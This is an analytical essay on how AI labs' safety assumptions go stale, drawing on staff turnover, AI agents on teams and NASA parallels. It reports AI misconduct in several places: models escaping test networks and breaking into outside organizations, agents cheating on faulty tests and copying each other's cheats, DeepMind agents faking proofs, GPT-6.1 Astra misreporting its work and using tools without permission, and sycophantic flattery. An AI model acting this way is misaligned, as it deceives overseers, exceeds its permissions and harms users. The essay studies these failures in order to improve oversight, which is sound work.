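| Turbulence (v) | Best turnover rate (u*) | How often the member is right at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 51% |

Without turnover, the member would be right 50 percent of the time in every row. Faster change requires more turnover but also limits how much turnover can help. The exact turnover rate isn't critical. At v = 0.02, the member is right 70 percent of the time with a turnover rate of 0.05 and 72 percent with a rate of 0.3.

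A lab shouldn't use these rates to plan its staffing. The model's periods have no fixed length, so a turnover rate of 0.14 could mean losing one employee in seven each year or, if a period is a month, about 85 percent of the staff within a year. How often newcomers arrive also depends on the size of the organization. A single position with a turnover rate of 0.14 gets a new occupant about every seven periods, while a team of 50 would get a newcomer that often at a rate of only 0.003. The model also assumes that hiring and training cost nothing.

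The best turnover rate also depends on whose knowledge counts. At v = 0.02, replacing the member every period would make the code right 96 percent of the time but the member only half the time. The code does so well because it never copies a false belief in Jo's model. March's version has a similar conflict of interest. Individuals gain from staying a long time in an organization where others come and go, so March expected people to seek secure positions for themselves while restricting them for everyone else.

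An organization still needs some source of new disagreement when the facts change and nobody checks them, and turnover is one such source. A safety team that retested its assumptions for every new model could keep up with the changes without anyone leaving.

### How quickly safety assumptions go out of date

The test network in the engineer's case was open all along, so the belief that it was sealed was false from the start. But the team probably also believed that a mistake in setting up a test would do little harm. This was presumably true for early models, which couldn't have broken into a company even with an open connection. It became false when the models improved, although nobody had changed the network.

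In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to revise their views on containment when procedures that had seemed good enough for earlier models proved inadequate. After their models broke out of test environments, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

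Beliefs about how models behave can become outdated just as fast. In early September, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that executives at both companies had argued that more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by October 3, OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new Astra model because it failed the company's own safety tests. One bad model doesn't refute a claim about how models behave most of the time, but a team that had relied on the trend and tested the new model less thoroughly would have misjudged it.

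Labs also give staff little time to absorb what they learn about one model before the next arrives. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best released model.

Suppose a lab builds a new model every three months, and each one makes 5 percent of the team's still-valid assumptions false. After two years and eight models, an engineer who learned only correct assumptions on arrival and never rechecked them would be wrong about roughly a third of them.

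Newcomers' knowledge also goes out of date. In March's model, a recruit's random beliefs are as likely to be right in period 100 as in period 1, however much reality has changed. A real recruit who spent the last two years testing weaker models may know less about the current one than the established staff do. Experience with corporate networks goes out of date more slowly, because the ways an "isolated" network turns out to be connected don't depend on the latest AI model. A newcomer with that experience can therefore still correct the staff about networks, even if their knowledge of models is out of date.

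### When dissenters leave first

In March's program, members leave at random, regardless of what they believe. In a real team, people who disagree may be more likely to quit, and then turnover can reduce the variety of beliefs rather than increase it.

A hypothetical team of 50 includes five people who doubt the test network. Ten people leave, and one of their ten replacements shares the doubt. If the ten leave at random, one doubter leaves on average, and the team still has five. If all five doubters are among the ten who leave, the team ends up with one. Turnover is 20 percent in both cases, so a manager who looks only at the turnover rate would miss the difference.

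Jo's formula for a single dissenter can also include resignation. Suppose the dissenter has a chance d of quitting in each period and the replacement doesn't share the doubt. For the code, a dissenter who quits is lost just like one who gives in, so the formula still works if p becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

With p = 0.1 and d = 0.3, this is 0.37. If the code learns slowly (q = 0.1), the chance of correcting the error falls from 53 percent without resignations to 23 percent. Slow socialization therefore helps little if the people who keep their doubts soon leave. If the code learns at q = 0.5, the chance falls less, from 91 to 73 percent. In practice, resignations are probably more common where the code learns slowly, because people who are ignored have more reason to leave.

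People also leave in groups. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), Tom Hurd, founder of the data company Zeki, describes research-minded staff leaving DeepMind to start companies and taking some friends with them. In June 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two colleagues from the AlphaFold work soon followed. If three people on a team share a doubt and each has an independent 20 percent chance of leaving during the year, the chance that all three leave is less than 1 percent. If they always leave together, the chance is 20 percent.

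The same account contains some evidence that people's outlook affects whether they leave. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that staff who arrived before 2023 expected to do research and then ended up making products for Google. If those people leave more often, the remaining staff will be more comfortable with the new priorities even if nobody has changed their mind. But the engineer was describing what people wanted to work on, which doesn't show that they held different beliefs about safety.

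When people leave a lab, their experience goes with them, whether or not they shared the lab's views. The AlphaFold2 paper lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left DeepMind. If a safety team lost a similar share of its test designers, it would still have the documents, but fewer people would remember which shortcuts the designers had taken. A recruit could then find it easier to question a test, because fewer people would be left to defend it, but harder to get an answer.

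### How many people leave the labs

The most detailed retention figures by company come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyzes public career data. It measured the share of each company's employees who were still there at the end of their second year. The last column gives the equivalent constant annual rate.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent share leaving per year |
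|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

If one of March's periods lasts a year, these rates are close to or somewhat above the 10 percent he simulated. If a period lasts a month, they come to between 1 and 2 percent per period, far below his 10 percent.

The data have serious limits. They come from self-written LinkedIn profiles and cover all employees rather than safety staff alone. The Meta figure covers the entire company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn profile. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic had only about 85 employees at the start of 2023 and now has more than 5,000, so the figure describes a small early group. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among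 Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautions that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess. SignalFire's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), gives no retention rates for individual labs, but it puts annual attrition among engineers at about 9 percent across 12 large technology companies.

For its newer figures on arrivals and departures, Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, excluding managers and non-technical staff. According to Nolan, Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki may undercount these roles, and measures differ between firms. Semafor reported SignalFire data showing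 that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left.

Anthropic hires 22 technical staff for each one who leaves, so fewer than 5 percent of these recruits replace somebody. The rest arrive because the company is growing, whereas newcomers in March's model replace people who leave. At DeepMind, about half of the recruits are replacements. If Anthropic's growth slowed sharply and its staff kept staying as long as they have so far, it would lose most of its supply of newcomers.

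A low departure rate can also mislead. People with doubts may be staying and raising them, or they may have given them up. Some may stay for financial reasons. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Most people in that position would presumably wait for it to vest. Their team would have longer to learn from their doubts, but they would have a financial reason not to cause trouble in the meantime.

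### The departures of 2026

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was February 9, 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* identifies him as the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and links his departure to others at OpenAI and xAI, including OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig's. In his farewell letter, later published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma praised his colleagues' integrity and kindness but wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." The letter didn't name a safety assumption he considered false.

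Sharma left Anthropic with a good deal of experience. In two years he had developed defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, helped deploy them and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. He had also set out his concerns about the organization in two internal documents, which a confidentiality agreement prevents him from sharing. Anthropic's staff can presumably still read them, but he is no longer there to answer replies or notice if nobody acts on his concerns.

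Coxon's resignation drew far more attention. Within days, his post about it had over 115 million views, according to Axios. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of racing toward AI that improves itself. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, not on safety. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but didn't call it fake. He also said he was leaving the industry, so no other lab will benefit directly from his doubts.

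Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and that the public can't see enough of what happens inside them. Josh Engels, who left Google, was also moving into independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). A lab loses less when a dissenter moves to an organization it listens to. If METR reviews Anthropic's work, for example, METR will have someone who knows from experience which questions to ask.

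David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in October. As Constantin reports, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and argued that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Of these departures, his comes closest to a dispute about an outdated factual assumption, that the company can find its mistakes by making them. He called his former colleagues smart and hardworking, so he evidently didn't think better people would solve the problem.

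OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

Three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, left OpenAI because the company dismissed them. Tech Times UK reported the dismissals on October 2 in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

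The researchers disagree. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its models. He says that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. The researchers' letter says Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI hasn't publicly given more detail, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

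The effect on the remaining staff may not depend on which account is right. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, have chilled a culture in which people spoke freely and disagreed openly about safety. Colleagues who don't know exactly why the three were dismissed may avoid anything that looks similar, including legitimate conversations with outside evaluators. Less of what the remaining staff know would then reach the code, and nothing more would come from those who left. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company could reduce this risk by explaining precisely which disclosures broke the rules and which would have been fine.

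These cases don't establish that dissenters leave first. People who resign over safety publish their reasons more often than people who leave for a better salary, so public letters make protest look more common than it is. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about ordinary motives for leaving, including cash offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of stock in companies about to go public. Many dissenters also stay, including two senior Anthropic researchers who publicly endorsed parts of Coxon's warning. Most of those who resigned objected to their company's pace or priorities, and none is known to have left because colleagues wouldn't check a particular test.

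A lab that kept recruits' first-week answers about the team's tests could check whether doubters left sooner than believers. Suppose 20 of 100 recruits doubted the test network, and eight of those 20 left within two years, compared with 16 of the other 80. Doubters would then have left at twice the rate of the others. That wouldn't prove they left because of their doubts, but it would be a reason to ask them why.

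### When rivals hire each other's staff

A recruit from another lab has learned a different code and is experienced enough for colleagues to take seriously. Such moves are common. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. However, SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. Anthropic therefore had more opportunity to learn from former OpenAI and DeepMind staff than those labs had to learn from former Anthropic staff. Some people do move the other way, such as the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic for OpenAI, according to VKTR's *A World in Peril*.

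Coxon, who worked at both companies, thinks OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," while Anthropic's understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first." Somebody who moves between the two could bring a different attitude to danger. But people who choose to move to Anthropic may already share its attitude, so they may bring fewer disagreements than the difference between the companies would suggest.

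Labs with very different attitudes may still share the same technical assumptions. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered within weeks of each other that their test environments hadn't contained their models. An engineer who had moved from one to the other that spring would probably have found the same confidence in containment there. Had the engineer moved after OpenAI's disclosure, they could have brought a very specific warning. Hires from a rival are most useful when that lab has learned from a failure and the others haven't yet.

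Suppose two labs each hold three false assumptions and share two of them. A recruit who holds all of the first lab's assumptions can correct only one of the second lab's errors, and hiring ten more like them would correct no others. To correct the two shared errors, the second lab needs someone who learned about safety elsewhere, perhaps in corporate security or at a nuclear plant.

Recruits from outside the labs don't always fill this gap, because some come from organizations that have worked on the same questions for years. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, after nearly seven years working on the potential impact of advanced AI at a philanthropic organization. Such a recruit can bring independent judgment and deep knowledge of the arguments about AI risk, but is less likely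 to know how often test networks leak.

Confidentiality also limits what people can pass on when they change employers. An engineer who saw a test fail at one lab may be free to suggest that a new team check that test, but not to describe what went wrong. The new team hears only an unexplained doubt from a newcomer, which is easier to dismiss than a detailed account of a failure.

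## AI agents as members of the team

Besides hiring people, labs add AI agents to their teams. These are models that plan and carry out long tasks with little human direction. An engineer who has no time to check the test network can ask an agent to do it, and an agent may have helped build the network.

### How much of the work agents do

In an August 2025 survey by Anthropic, its engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) considered a similar Anthropic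 survey weak evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

METR has since examined internal data as well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

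These figures don't separate safety work from other work, but agents do safety research too. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the high score is weaker evidence about the models Anthropic deploys than it seemed.

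### Many copies with the same beliefs

Human newcomers spend months as outsiders, but an agent reads the team's documents before it starts work, so nobody can ask it for an outsider's first impressions. If those documents describe the test network as sealed, the agent will probably proceed on that basis, as if its socialization rate were close to 1 from the start. The prompt misled the models in Anthropic's containment incidents in the same way, and a lab briefs its working agents much as it briefs the models it tests.

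Copies of a model have also had the same training, which makes them more alike than recruits who took the same courses. They don't always act alike, because a model normally generates its text partly at random. How much this randomness helps to catch errors depends on the kind of error. If every copy has an independent 5 percent chance of detecting a false assumption, at least one of 100 copies will almost certainly detect it. But if the model only ever detects the same 5 percent of false assumptions, 100 copies will find no more than one does. A lab could find out which case is closer to the truth by giving many copies work that contains errors it has already discovered.

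### Adding machines and replacing people

*Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021) simulates organizations in which both people and machine-learning systems contribute knowledge. The systems reduced the need for people to search for new ideas. *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) explains that the systems can prompt an organization to pursue new directions, so people don't have to explore unorthodox ideas themselves. Machines can therefore be a source of variety in these simulations.

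People's adjustments to the systems usually helped, but under some conditions they stopped helping or did harm. Relying on machine-made knowledge could help in a changing environment only if the organization invested heavily in setting up the systems and coordinated them well with people. Like March's fast learners, a system that people correct to match their own view stops being a source of disagreement. An agent that has read the team's documents already matches the team's view before anyone corrects it.

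Sturm also studied a real group of traders who worked with a machine-learning system. The traders and the system learned from each other and did better together than either did alone. But traders soon find out from the result of a trade whether they or the system was right, and a lab gets no such feedback about a blind spot.

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, are more concerned about what an organization can lose when machine learning replaces human decisions. They argue that rich organizational learning depends on people who develop diverse ways of acting by engaging with their environment and reasoning about it. The engineer, for example, learned from working on "isolated" networks that they leak. If agents take over that work, fewer people will gain the experience that leads someone to doubt the isolation.

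The two papers are compatible, because adding a machine to a group is different from replacing people with it. Suppose five human reviewers each have an independent 20 percent chance of spotting a false assumption. Together they have a 67 percent chance. Adding a model with a 50 percent chance, also independent, raises the group's chance to 84 percent. But if the lab instead replaces four of the five people with copies of that model, and the copies all notice the same things, the group's chance falls to 60 percent, even though the average reviewer is better.

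### How cheating spreads through a shared record

A mistake can also pass between agents while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Cheating made all the tests pass, which removed the team's only sign that one of them was faulty.

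The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Agents could also start cheating without seeing an example. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with four of 68 whose instructions lacked that sentence and whose record was empty.

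The record resembles March's organizational code because agents learned from it whether it was right or wrong. It also influenced them more than the written rule did. Even if a lab's documents tell agents to report faulty tests, the agents could instead follow whatever the system last accepted.

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents permission and shows them a method that works, while a rejected cheat still shows them the method.

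Warnings worked much better when the system hadn't yet marked the cheat as accepted. After a teammate warned them in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a verdict, compared with 82 percent if it showed the same cheat as accepted. In another experiment without verdicts, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and two after a second warning. Doubts about the test network may likewise have more effect if someone raises them before the team approves results that depend on the network.

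Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of whom saw the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. After three rounds, 30 percent of agents were cheating when the honest ones kept quiet, and 12 percent when the honest ones posted warnings. But none cheated when they moved on to a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

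Something similar happened among 100 Google DeepMind agents trying to prove mathematical statements. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fakes while looking for useful techniques. According to the website tbreak, the agents cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. Someone checking the library hourly could have missed the whole episode.

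About 24 percent of those agents audited fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no means of stopping the exploit. They still had doubts, but the platform had no process for learning from them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a different incident, in which there is so far no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. The foundation suggests that agents were unlikely to find the message board that spread the behavior unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. As with hiring, a group can end up without dissenters because of who joins it, even if no one in it has changed their mind.

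These results are weak evidence about human safety teams. No people took part in the experiments, and Vaid expected agents to follow the group partly because they learn from human writing. If agents conform because they learned to imitate people, their conformity isn't independent evidence that people conform. The agents also had a written rule against what they were doing, whereas an engineer who accepts that the network is sealed sincerely believes it. The experiments therefore show more about how a bad practice can spread than about how a false belief does.

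### When nobody tests the whole system

A team can also stop checking an assumption without any change in its members' beliefs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals with the available data, so they had to choose between safety and lower costs.

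In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points. A lab therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the team's results on another task.

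Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. Coders in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, discover that it harmed patients, and try to fix the harm once they found it. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but adjusting statistically for those three behaviors reduced the difference to four points. A Claude model identified the behaviors from transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which could exaggerate the connection between the behaviors and the scores, although the model had to support its judgments with quotations. The connection was weaker on the recommender task.

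Several natural remedies didn't reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams that did both scored 32 points higher than ordinary teams. The specification alone added 15 points, apparently by making agents more cautious, since it didn't make them test the complete program more often.

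The agents on each team had the same training, yet they checked more when one of them had overall responsibility. Shared beliefs therefore don't fully determine what a group of agents will overlook. Srinivasan and colleagues cite studies of bystanders in emergencies and the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster as human parallels, but they tested only Claude models. A human safety team may already have a named person in charge of containment. If so, its main risk is that this person is mistaken.

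### Agents as outsiders on demand

Agents could also make blind spots easier to find. A lab can get a newcomer at any time, without hiring anyone, by starting a fresh agent and leaving the team's documents out of its instructions. It can't make an established engineer forget what the team believes. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Before every test, a safety team could ask a fresh agent to look for routes out of the network without telling it that the network is supposed to be sealed.

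A lab can also instruct agents to doubt. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, and it still rejected nearly every cheat. This may have worked better than the reviews Srinivasan and colleagues tried because a cheat is visible in the code, while a program's effect on patients appears only when someone runs the whole system. An agent assigned to doubt the test network therefore needs permission to probe it, not just read about it.

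Models from different developers are another source of disagreement. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. If one model always notices the same 5 percent of false assumptions, extra copies of it won't find more, while adding a rival's model that notices an unrelated 5 percent would nearly double the number found. However, a lab may hesitate to give a competitor's model access to its test systems, and models trained on much of the same text may share many errors.

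Agents can also check far more assumptions than people have time for. Anthropic's supervision project cost about $22 in computing per hour of agent work, so an hour on each of 1,000 assumptions would cost about $22,500. Suppose ten of the 1,000 are false, and the agents flag eight of those and 5 percent of the true ones. People would then have about 57 reports to read, eight of which would reveal real errors. Even a busy team could manage that, provided someone is assigned to read them.

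Anthropic has Claude review proposed changes to its code. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past human engineers and caused incidents on claude.ai. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and it may be worse at catching its own mistakes than at catching those of human engineers. The problem is more serious in checking whether a model hides its goals, because a copy of that model is a poor judge of whether it does.

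## How wrong safety assumptions at AI labs came to light

The best-documented cases of organizations discovering false safety assumptions come from NASA, which lost the shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003 with everyone on board. Engineers had seen the fault behind each loss many times on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle had returned safely.

### Anomalies that NASA came to accept

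*Challenger* broke apart because hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and under the original design hot gas should never have damaged them. But engineers found an eroded ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and more after later flights.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers investigated each damaged O-ring with tests and calculations, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recommended flying again. The next damaged O-ring then looked like something they already understood. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

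Safe landings made the engineers' conclusion look better supported than it was. The shuttle program had flown 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last flight. Even if the joint had a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster on every flight, the chance of completing all 24 safely would have been 38 percent, so those successes couldn't show whether the risk was tolerable.

*Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth because insulating foam from its fuel tank had hit the left wing during launch. NASA's own requirements said the tank shouldn't shed debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights for which it had pictures. NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them. The board observed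 that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have to prove it was safe.

Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster supports one part of the hypothesis about AI labs, that honest and careful people can come to share a false belief about safety. She rejects the view that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. She argues that schedule pressure mattered largely because people had come to see working under it as normal.

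The Challenger disaster lends much less support to the part about newcomers. The engineers who accepted the damaged rings had come to believe the damage was acceptable over successive flights, rather than being taught so in their first weeks. Hierarchy and the schedule also explain the launch decision better than socialization does. The night before the launch, specialists at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching in such cold weather. They weren't newcomers either. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them.

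Socialization could help explain why much the same thing happened again 17 years later, after many of the staff had changed. The newer staff may have learned from others that a familiar anomaly is acceptable. But NASA was still short of money and time, and those pressures could have produced the same habit again without anyone passing it on. The board described pressure to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station. Neither investigation compared groups that absorbed recruits quickly with groups that did so slowly, so we can't tell from NASA's history which explanation is right.

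### Testers who felt that something was off

OpenAI faced a similar conflict in April 2025, when its numbers looked good but specialists were uneasy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had assumed that an update was fit for release if it did well on the company's tests and users in a small trial liked it. Neither measure covered sycophancy. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Their impressions led OpenAI to consider holding the update back, but it went ahead because the trial users had responded well.

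The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The company had probably held the assumption behind the decision for much longer than a weekend, since it had released five major updates to the model in about a year.

The testers noticed a problem that the tests did not detect. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who had "internalized" the Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave, so they were thoroughly socialized. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and learning it may well have helped them recognize that the model was misbehaving. This favors the rival hypothesis that a strong shared standard helps people notice errors.

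In March's terms, OpenAI failed to learn from its members (a low q). Fast socialization (a high p) was not the problem, and slower onboarding would have changed nothing, because members still had their doubts when OpenAI made its decision.

Hindsight makes the testers' unease look more significant than it may have seemed at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt that something was off about a model that turned out to be fine. Ignoring them this time was a mistake, but a more understandable one if such false alarms were common.

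OpenAI's testing also helped to hide the problem, because it had tested several changes to the model separately and each had looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for responses that got a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI said they were asking for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. An overly agreeable answer can do more damage there than in a question about spreadsheets.

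Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if testers' judgment was the only evidence. But it wrote that real-world use would keep helping it spot subtler problems, an approach close to the trial and error that David Robinson objected to when he resigned.

### A release that OpenAI's own tests stopped

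OpenAI did block a release over deception nearly 17 months later. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, shortly before its planned October debut. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had and hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead. She said it sometimes used outside tools without permission, even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

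The assumption was that a more capable successor would behave at least as well as the model it replaced. OpenAI caught the problem before it could cause harm outside the company, because researchers had a test for the behavior and an earlier model for comparison. It is unclear how much time passed between the first researcher's concern and the decision to cancel.

In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress and rarely to decide whether a model could launch. The cancellation suggests that the company had since changed its organizational code, though perhaps not because of the sycophancy episode. Zeff points out that the decision came after a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue, which would have made any lab more cautious.

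Pressure to release evidently doesn't always stop a lab from cancelling a model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed". GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier in September, and two more models had followed the week before the cancellation.

However, OpenAI already knew that models could deceive people and was already measuring deception when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests found a danger the company was looking for, so the case isn't an example of someone discovering a blind spot.

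### The test network that nobody had checked

Anthropic's belief that its test network was sealed was a blind spot, since nobody is known to have been checking it. The earliest of the four known break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company began its review on July 23, so the belief went uncorrected for at least about six months.

The error came to light quickly once someone looked. OpenAI disclosed its own escape on July 21. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three of the incidents by July 24. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

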